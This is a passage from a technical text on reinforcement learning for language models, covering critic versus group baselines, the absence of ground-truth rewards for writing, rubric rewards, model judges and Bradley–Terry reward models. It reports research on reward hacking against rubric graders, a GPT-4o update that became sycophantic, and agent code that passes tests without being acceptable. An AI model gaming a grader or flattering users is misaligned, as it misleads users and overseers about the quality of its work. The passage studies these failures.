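Group baselines require several answers per prompt, and generating answers takes a lot of compute. *PEARL* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to fix real software bugs, rollouts took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many processors for rollouts as for training. If the total number of answers per update is fixed, going from 8 to 16 answers per prompt reduces the RLOO baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13 at a pass rate of 0.5, but halves the number of prompts.

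A group also can't be used for training until its slowest answer is finished. If one answer in ten takes very long, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow answer. Many systems keep updating the policy while other answers are still being generated, so the quick answers in such a group come from an outdated policy by the time training uses them.

When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. For pass/fail scores with pass rate $p$, a group of $K$ answers has equal scores with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. With eight answers, that is less than 1% at $p = 0.5$, but 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 66% at $p = 0.05$. Equal scores don't bias RLOO's gradient, but they waste the computation that went into the answers.

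### How the best choice depends on batch size

Most comparisons between critics and groups use a single batch size, which is the number of answers per policy update. Wei and colleagues varied it in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used three kinds of task:

- **Control:** a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions.
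- **Mathematics:** a 3-billion-parameter model writing answers of up to 4,096 tokens.
- **Terminal tasks:** a 4-billion-parameter model running commands on a computer for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, with hidden tests to score the result.

PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss, but PPO sampled one answer per prompt and GRPO sampled up to 16. PPO's $\lambda$ followed the length-based rule from VAPO, in which a smaller constant $\alpha$ makes PPO rely more on the critic. In a long answer, the final score's weight in the first token's advantage is 0.00005 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.51 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

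Wei and colleagues explain the trade-off by the direction of the gradient, since common optimizers largely ignore its length. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat g_B$ an estimate from a batch of $B$ answers. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On average it is about

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

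The alignment $c$ is the cosine between $g$ and the estimator's average, so it measures bias in direction. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one answer, divided by the squared length of the estimator's average. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise, but it cannot raise the estimate's cosine with $g$ above $c$.

Suppose a critic-based estimator has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, and a group-based one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 answers, the cosines are 0.46 for the critic and 0.30 for the group. With 10,000 answers, they are 0.79 and 0.95. The two are equal at

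$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{critic}}^2\,\nu_{\text{group}} - c_{\text{group}}^2\,\nu_{\text{critic}}}{c_{\text{group}}^2 - c_{\text{critic}}^2}$$

which is about 1,220 answers here. If the critic is nearly unbiased, the denominator is small and the crossover comes very late.

Longer tasks should also delay the crossover. A single score at the end is used for every action, and the upper bound on the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. In HalfCheetah, the group method's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. Wei and colleagues checked the cosine formula against a reference gradient from about two million episodes and found a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in the pendulum task.

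The training results with language models fit this account. The table gives average test scores in percent:

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
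| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting outperformed GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 answers per update and by 1.9 with 16. In terminal tasks, it outperformed GRPO by 4.7 points with 128 answers and by 5.9 with 512. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched the PPO runs that relied lightly on the critic and outperformed the one that relied on it heavily.

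The control tasks showed the effect of episode length more directly. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ at 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and only at 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions per episode, PPO with a larger $\alpha$ was still ahead at 65,536 episodes per update.

A critic also has to be worth the computation it requires. In terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer who trained only once would need about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. But with 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

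The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so their error bars cover only repeated tests of the same trained model. Wei and colleagues used one starting model for each kind of language task and a fixed number of updates. They tested their account of bias and noise against measured gradients only in the control tasks. The learned critics also received information that the policy did not, such as reference solutions in mathematics and the grading tests in terminal tasks. Removing this information changed the average mathematics score by at most 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues didn't try removing it in terminal tasks, so part of the critic's lead there may depend on information that isn't available in other tasks.

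### What extra information the critic may use

Venkatraman and colleagues tested how much hidden information helps a critic. At $\lambda = 1$, extra information $z_t$ leaves the policy gradient unbiased if it is independent of the next token once the prefix is known:

$$z_t \perp y_t \mid s_t$$

Earlier critics received reference answers and other answers to the same prompt, and both meet this condition. Feedback on the answer itself generally doesn't. The RLOO baseline also meets it, since it is a simple critic that sees only the other answers' scores and averages them.

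Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task, with $\lambda = 1$ throughout. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, the critic received the correct answer. In CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output or finds a suitable input, the critic received the three other answers in the group and their scores. In Sudoku, where the model fills in one cell per turn, the critic received the solved grid.

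The informed critic gave the highest training scores in every experiment. In CodeIO, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while the informed one did better. The informed critic is useful for tasks without a reference solution because any group of answers can supply the extra information. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle before it can tell whether a partly filled grid has a solution.

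These results are training scores, and the comparisons gave each method the same number of answers rather than the same amount of computation. The critics needed two extra machines with eight processors each, which doubled the hardware for Reasoning Gym and increased it by half for Sudoku. With as much hardware as the critic runs used, the group method could have sampled more answers.

In a side experiment on Reasoning Gym, lowering the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to about 0.99989 clearly improved both critics' results. At that value, the final score keeps about 40% of its weight over 8,192 tokens. Comparisons that try only 0.95 and 1 don't test values in this range.

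### Combining the two baselines

A critic usually starts out worse than the group average and improves with training. Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, therefore mixes the two:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{RLOO}} + \rho\,\hat V(s_{i,t})$$

In the group with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, each failed answer has an RLOO baseline of 0.67. If the critic predicts 0.6 before a mistake in one of them and 0.2 after it, and $\rho = 0.4$, the mixed baseline falls from 0.64 to 0.48. The token with the mistake then gets an advantage of −0.64, and the next one gets −0.48.

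TETHER starts at $\rho = 0$. After each batch, it finds the $\rho$ that would have given the smallest squared error in predicting the observed scores and adds it to a running average, which it uses for the next batch. Using the updated average on the same batch would make the baseline depend on the scores of the answers it applies to. A mixture can be more accurate than either of its parts when their errors partly cancel.

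In a second set of experiments, TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It did better than the group average on Reasoning Gym and on MiniF2F, a set of formal theorem-proving problems, but only matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, switch between the baselines instead of mixing them. For each group of answers, EVPO computes the critic's explained variance against the observed scores. If it is positive, EVPO uses the critic, and otherwise the group average. To see why zero is the threshold, let $P_V$ be the variance of the true values across prefixes, $P_E$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $N$ the noise in the scores. Then

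$$\text{EV} = \frac{P_V - P_E}{P_V + N}$$

The critic's errors vary less than the values themselves exactly when this is positive. Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. The table gives each method's best success rate in percent on two grid puzzles, a simulated online shop and competition mathematics:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
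| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

Each figure comes from 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The rule also has two theoretical weaknesses. Constant errors don't affect variance, so a critic that is always 0.3 too high can pass the test. EVPO uses a group's scores to choose the baseline for that same group, which TETHER avoids. Both methods need groups as well as a critic, so they still require extra answers and memory for the critic.

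### One answer per prompt for agents

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, drop the group. Their method, SAO, trains on each answer as soon as it is finished and uses a critic to estimate the baseline. To make the critic good enough, they pretrain it on more data, update it twice for every policy update, and freeze its attention layers, which had caused unstable gradients. When an agent's tool returns text, SAO skips it and compares the value at the end of one action with the value at the start of the next. It also ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them.

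Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with 128 answers per update. The table compares SAO with GRPO, which used the same rule for ignoring tokens:

| Test | GRPO (%) | SAO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight scores for each prompt reduced AIME accuracy to 79.8%, about the same as before training. Training on one answer per prompt therefore depends heavily on the critic. Qi and colleagues' BPCO, which also trains this way, matched or beat a group baseline in their experiments.

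Hou and colleagues also simulated a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training and a language model judged the results. SAO adapted faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 scores, because that average still reflected the old preference. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO to train it for agent tasks. All the comparisons with GRPO used batches of 128. Wei and colleagues would also expect a critic to help at that size, so the comparisons don't show which method is better with thousands of answers.

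AC2, a method from Wen and colleagues, also uses the critic in place of the final score. It restarts from a stored partial solution, writes several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and scores each one by the critic's prediction at its end. It does this only on problems where the critic has recently been accurate and the policy has found at least one correct solution. On olympiad proofs, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with AC2 exceeded GRPO's best score of 18.5% while using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. Without the accuracy check, progress stalled early.

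### A guide to the choice

The table gives rough advice based on these results. The batch sizes come mainly from Wei and colleagues' experiments with two small language models, and the crossover will probably come later on longer tasks. A good critic here is one that predicts observed scores clearly better than a constant does and, ideally, also ranks possible next steps better than chance.

| Length of task | Cost of a rollout | Answers per update | Quality of the critic | Reasonable choice |
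| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Low | 1,000 or more | Any | Group average (RLOO or GRPO) |
| Short | Low | Up to about 250 | Good | Critic, with $\lambda$ close to 1 |
| Short | Low | Up to about 250 | Poor or still improving | TETHER or EVPO |
| Short, with distinct steps | Very low | Any | Poor at ranking steps | Rollouts from step boundaries (VinePPO) |
| Long, with tools | High | Up to about 500 | Good | Critic with one answer per prompt (SAO) |
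| Long, with tools | High | Up to about 500 | Poor | Pretrain the critic first, or use a group average |
| Long, with tools | Moderate | 2,000 or more | Any | Group average, unless waiting for slow answers is costly |
| Very long | High | Small | Accurate on the problem at hand | Critic's prediction in place of the final score (AC2) |

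## Why most writing tasks have no ground-truth reward

Every method so far has assumed that a finished text gets a score straight away. If nobody can supply a correct score, sampling more texts or training a better critic doesn't help.

### What a ground-truth reward has to do

A ground-truth reward is a computable function that gives the true score of any finished text the policy might write. It has to handle texts its author never imagined, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well. Its scores have to be correct, not just agree with experts most of the time. It also has to take little enough time and compute to run hundreds or thousands of times for every update.

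Games such as chess meet these conditions almost perfectly, since their rules define who has won. Formal proofs come close, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant.

A checker is any program that scores a finished text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives exact matching and unit tests as the usual checkers for mathematics and programming. Exact matching compares only the final answer with a stored one, so it can reward a faulty argument that ends in the right answer (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs.

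A program can sometimes check part of a writing task. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. A few lines of code can check the first letter of each sentence, but they would also accept a poem that only repeats the one-word sentence "Goldfish."

### No formula for a good text

Most writing tasks have no ground-truth reward because a program can't determine from the text alone how good the writing is. A summary should be accurate and brief and should keep what matters, but what matters depends on the reader, and there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against brevity. An explanation succeeds if the reader understands the subject afterwards, which a program can't check by examining the text. The right tone for a letter depends on how well the two people know each other. Harmlessness also depends on the reader, since the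 same dosage instructions may help a nurse and endanger someone else.

Trying harder to write the formula down would not fully solve this. Lambert cites theorems from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. They show that no method can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once, though some theorists avoid this result by assuming that one can compare how much different people care. Preferences also change over time and with how the options are presented on screen. Giving a text a single score therefore involves choosing whose judgement counts, and in what setting.

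### What human judgement costs

When no formula can score a text, the standard is what people think of it, and people take a long time to judge. At one minute each, judging the 46,080 completions in the earlier rollout example would take 768 hours, and the 512 original answers in that update alone would take eight and a half hours. By comparison, a whole PPO iteration for the 7-billion-parameter model in the VinePPO experiments took about five minutes.

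One minute is too low an estimate for comparing specialized work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations compared work by AI models and by other professionals, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a label from a language model at less than a cent. Judging the 46,080 completions for a single update would cost about $46,000 at $1 per judgement and about $460 at one cent.

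### How often people agree

How often human raters agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, raters gave the same pass/fail verdict 99.8% of the time. The criteria were factual checks, such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance.

People agree much less when they judge which of two texts is better. Agreement was close to 80% for the 300 pairs of answers in *TaP* (2025), and 71% among the professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study. When people relabelled pairs that already had human labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), they matched the original label on 81% of pairs with a fairly objective answer and 76% of more subjective ones. Guessing would give about 50% agreement if ties are rare.

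Scores on a scale vary too. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders wrote their own rubrics and then scored answers to business questions. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

Individuals aren't very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their choices after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between people reflects inconsistency within each person.

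*Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites research that found disagreement on subjective tasks was reproducible and reflected real differences in interpretation. When people disagree because they value different things, a vote measures only which view is more common among the people paid to judge. Paying for enough votes would solve the problem if every comparison had a right answer and people made independent mistakes. In that case, 71% agreement would mean that each person was right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote among three people would be right about 92% of the time.

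### Texts that nobody has judged

Labels can rarely be reused to spread their cost, because each one applies only to the text that someone judged, and the policy keeps writing new texts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a new answer will almost never match a labelled one. Unit tests, by contrast, can run on a program that nobody has seen before.

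A model trained on the labels can score new texts, but it has to generalize from the labeled ones. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as training changes the policy, its texts become less like those the reward model learned from. Small changes in wording can also change the score substantially.

Developers therefore try to keep collecting labels on the current model's texts as the model changes. Lambert says that a typical contract with a data supplier provides weekly batches for six weeks, and that a small contract costs about $500,000. Llama 2's developers collected data in 14 stages. At five minutes per update, a policy could go through about 2,000 updates between weekly batches.

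### What passing the tests shows

Developers now train models on medical advice, science questions and open-ended writing without waiting for people to score each answer, and the models often improve. The scores come from checkers, written rubrics and language models acting as judges, but any of these scores can differ from the true quality of a text.

Even in programming, work can pass a good checker and still fall well short of the real goal. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with unit tests. Four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed 296 of these changes as they would in normal work. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after an adjustment for inconsistency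 among the reviewers. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would, and the newest agent dated from late 2025. The study therefore doesn't measure what current agents can do, but it does show that passing the tests doesn't make a change acceptable to a maintainer.

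Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests require implementation details that are not in the task description, so correct programs fail. Others barely check the requested feature, so incomplete programs pass. Human reviewers found this second fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A policy trained on such tests would learn to satisfy them even where they are wrong.

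### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into separate criteria. Usually a language model writes a rubric for each prompt in advance, and another model checks each answer against it during training. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether the answer lists exactly five artifacts from different cultures. Others, such as whether it "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery", still require taste to judge.

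Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grading model sets $g_k = 1$ if the criterion describes the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

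For a question about a sprained ankle, the weights might be 5 for advising rest, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending heat on the first day. An answer that advises rest, never mentions a doctor, and doesn't recommend heat scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Rubrics have extended reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code. Lambert writes that rubrics have brought meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factuality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used a checker for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results from the combination than from either alone. Language models can apply precise criteria reliably. In *MKA*, the automated grader disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about one criterion in 26.

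The harder part is writing criteria that capture what matters. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) found that open-ended questions lead to vague rubrics. Carelessly narrowing the questions introduced made-up references that no model could verify, so every answer failed and GRPO had no training signal. The QUBRIC method rewrites each question around key points supplied by a stronger model, and drops questions that still don't separate good answers from bad ones.

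### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge texts as a whole, either by scoring each one or by choosing the better of two. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues for comparing pairs, because separate scores distinguish poorly between good answers and are easier for a policy to exploit.

On some measures, model judges agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. In the business study, 40% of automated scores were within ten points of a human score. But matching human agreement is a low standard for a ground truth, because the professionals themselves often disagreed.

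Model judges also make systematic errors. Lambert describes a tendency for them to favour their own writing, as do Pan, Liang and Lin, who also report that the order of two answers can affect the verdict. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but models that share a bias will agree on the same mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than labels from models.

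### When the score rises and quality does not

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a rubric reward can drift from quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grading model (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models not used in training served as a reference panel. For each interval of 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

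| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| Best score on HealthBench | 0.293, then a decline | 0.316, at the end of training |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The grader's typical errors were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for a claim the answer never made. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450, which confirmed that it had stopped improving.

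The problem was also visible in the policy's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns what the rubric requires. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

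The strong grader fixed only part of the problem. The three judges on the panel preferred the answers of the model given medical training with that grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

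The likely cause is that the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated is much harder than listing the facts it should include. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights. They also ran each configuration only once, and the judges without a rubric were language models, which may have their own biases. HealthBench can't settle the question either, because about three quarters of its weight is also on things an answer should contain.

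Scores from real users can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model too ready to flatter and agree with people. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The ratings recorded whether users liked an answer, and people often like being agreed with.

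### Too many rollouts, or nothing to score them with

When a value estimate needs too many rollouts, the problem is a lack of computation, which fewer prefixes, a critic or more hardware can ease. More computation doesn't solve the problem for a letter of condolence, because a model can already write a thousand endings in minutes, but there is no correct score for any of them.

Different kinds of error in a stand-in score affect value estimates differently. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict at random on 18% of texts. In the running example, the values after steps A and B would appear to be 0.76 and 0.31 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. The order is still right, and the noise mainly increases the number of rollouts needed. Telling apart two values near 0.5 takes about 2.4 times as many as it would with an error-free judge.

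Suppose the judge is always right about texts that go through A, but step B leads to long, confident answers, and the judge accepts 95% of the bad ones along with all the good ones. The estimated value after B is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96, which is higher than the 0.9 after A. More rollouts would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. If training made the policy always choose B, the average score would rise from about 0.94 to 0.96, while the share of acceptable texts would fall from 48% to 20%.

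The tests for critics described earlier would not catch this error, because they compare the critic's predictions with scores from the same judge. A critic could predict those scores perfectly and still steer the policy toward worse texts. Detecting the error requires judgements from another source.

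## Turning comparisons between texts into a reward

No program can score a letter of condolence, but people can read two letters and pick the better one. A developer can collect many such choices and train a model to score the preferred texts higher. This is an explicit reward model, unlike a reward computed from a tuned model's own probabilities.

### Why raters compare texts instead of scoring them

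Scores from different raters are only useful together if the raters share a scale. Suppose one rater gives two letters 8 and 6 out of 10, and a stricter rater gives them 5 and 3. They agree about which letter is better, but their pooled scores would reflect the strictness of the raters as well as the quality of the letters. Asking each rater to choose the better letter instead removes the effect of strictness.

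Lambert describes training on comparisons as common practice, with ratings mostly serving as extra information, but also lists as an open question whether pairwise choices capture preferences in the form developers intend. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on practice than on experiments. Some interfaces have raters mark how much better the preferred text is, on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers usually reduce the answer to a single choice before training, though Llama 2's developers required a larger gap between the two texts' scores when raters had a stronger preference.

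Raters only choose between the texts they are given, so the one they prefer may still be bad. They also respond to length, formatting, flattery and the opening words, and these biases end up in the data.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of such choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that every text has a hidden score $r$. The chance that a rater prefers one text to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

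$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gap between two texts' rewards is the log-odds that the text with the higher reward is preferred. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance.

The reward model $\hat r$ usually has the same architecture as a critic, but gives its score only at the last token. For each comparison, with chosen text $y_c$ and rejected text $y_r$, training reduces the loss

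$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice.

| Gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

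The push is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap. It is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and almost zero for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

If 73 of 100 raters prefer the first of two letters, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(73/27) = 0.99$. If all 100 prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The same is true for the many pairs that get only one label, and their gaps stay moderate only because the model has to fit many similar pairs at once. Lambert notes that developers usually make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

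The model also makes the strong assumption that the preference rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each reward gap is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so 88% should prefer A to C. Raters' actual choices may not follow this rule.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

The loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding any constant $c(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$ doesn't change the fit. It raises the value of every prefix of that prompt by $c(x)$ but leaves the advantages the same, because they are differences. Values from different prompts are therefore not comparable. A policy with a value of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another may be doing better on the second. The offsets also inflate a critic's explained variance, since a critic can predict them without predicting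 anything about response quality. Subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's score removes the offsets.

A value is an average of scores, so it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose everyone prefers letter 1 to letter 2 and letter 2 to letter 3. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do scores of 3, 1 and 0. Now take one prefix that always leads to letter 2, and another that leads to letter 1 or letter 3 with equal probability. The second prefix has a value of 1.5 under both sets of scores, but the first has a value of 2 under the first set and 1 under the second, so the preferences don't determine which prefix is better. When raters disagree, the Bradley–Terry model converts the rate of disagreement into a distance between scores, which is correct only if real disagreement follows the logistic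 curve.

Raters may also be judging something other than total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people often judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has the higher total reward so far because it hasn't yet been penalized for crashing, but most people would probably prefer the second. They model such choices by regret, the amount by which the decisions reduced the best achievable expected return. In a grid-world task, regret predicted human choices better than total reward did, and training with it tended to produce better policies.

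The models make the same predictions for two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start from the same state, adding a token has only one possible result, and no reward remains after the answer ends. An answer's regret is therefore the best achievable score minus its own score, and the best achievable score cancels when the two regrets are compared.

The difference matters when raters compare single steps or unfinished drafts. If they judge by regret and a developer treats the fitted numbers as ordinary rewards, each number is really the step's advantage under the best possible policy. Adding up the numbers still to come from a prefix $s$ gives, on average,

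$$V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*$ is the value under that best policy. A draft that no writer could rescue gets 0, while a draft that the policy completes well 90% of the time gets −0.1 if a perfect writer would always succeed. The hopeless draft therefore looks better. Advantages survive this mistake, because the $V^*$ terms cancel once each step's own fitted reward is included.

People who compare unfinished drafts may also imagine how each will continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model the choice as depending on the reward so far plus the rater's estimate of future reward, and fit the two parts separately. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the right reward even if the rater's expectations are wrong. If a developer instead treats the whole judgement as reward, a value computed from it counts the future twice, once in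 the rater's estimate and again when the policy writes the continuation.

Limited attention is a problem even with complete texts. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = h + w\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a rater would find after careful thought, $w \geq 0$ is the attention the rater actually pays, and $h$ is a default habit, such as choosing the longer text. Suppose 73% of raters choose the first of two letters, so that $\ell = 1$. At least three explanations fit:

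| Explanation | True difference $\Delta$ | Attention $w$ | Habit $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first letter is somewhat better | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is much better, but few raters notice why | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| It is worse, but raters favour its format | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The argument holds for any dataset because, for any rewards and any levels of attention, setting $h = \ell - w\Delta$ for each pair reproduces the observed choices exactly. More votes would make the 73% estimate more precise, but neither they nor a larger reward model would rule out any of the three explanations. Telling the explanations apart requires outside information about attention or habits.

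If attention were equally low for every pair, all the gaps would shrink by the same factor and the values would keep their order. But when attention varies, values computed from the fitted reward give too little weight to merits and faults that are hard to spot. A strong habit can make training favour the worse letter.

The fitted ranking can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, texts A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. About 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because the difference between those two is easier to see. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A prefix that leads to A would then have a lower value than one that leads to B.

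Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Some patterns, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, can't come from any single set of scores. These patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds among 32 models, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is real but small, and it doesn't show that limited attention was the cause, because pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce it.

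### What rollouts estimate once there is a reward model

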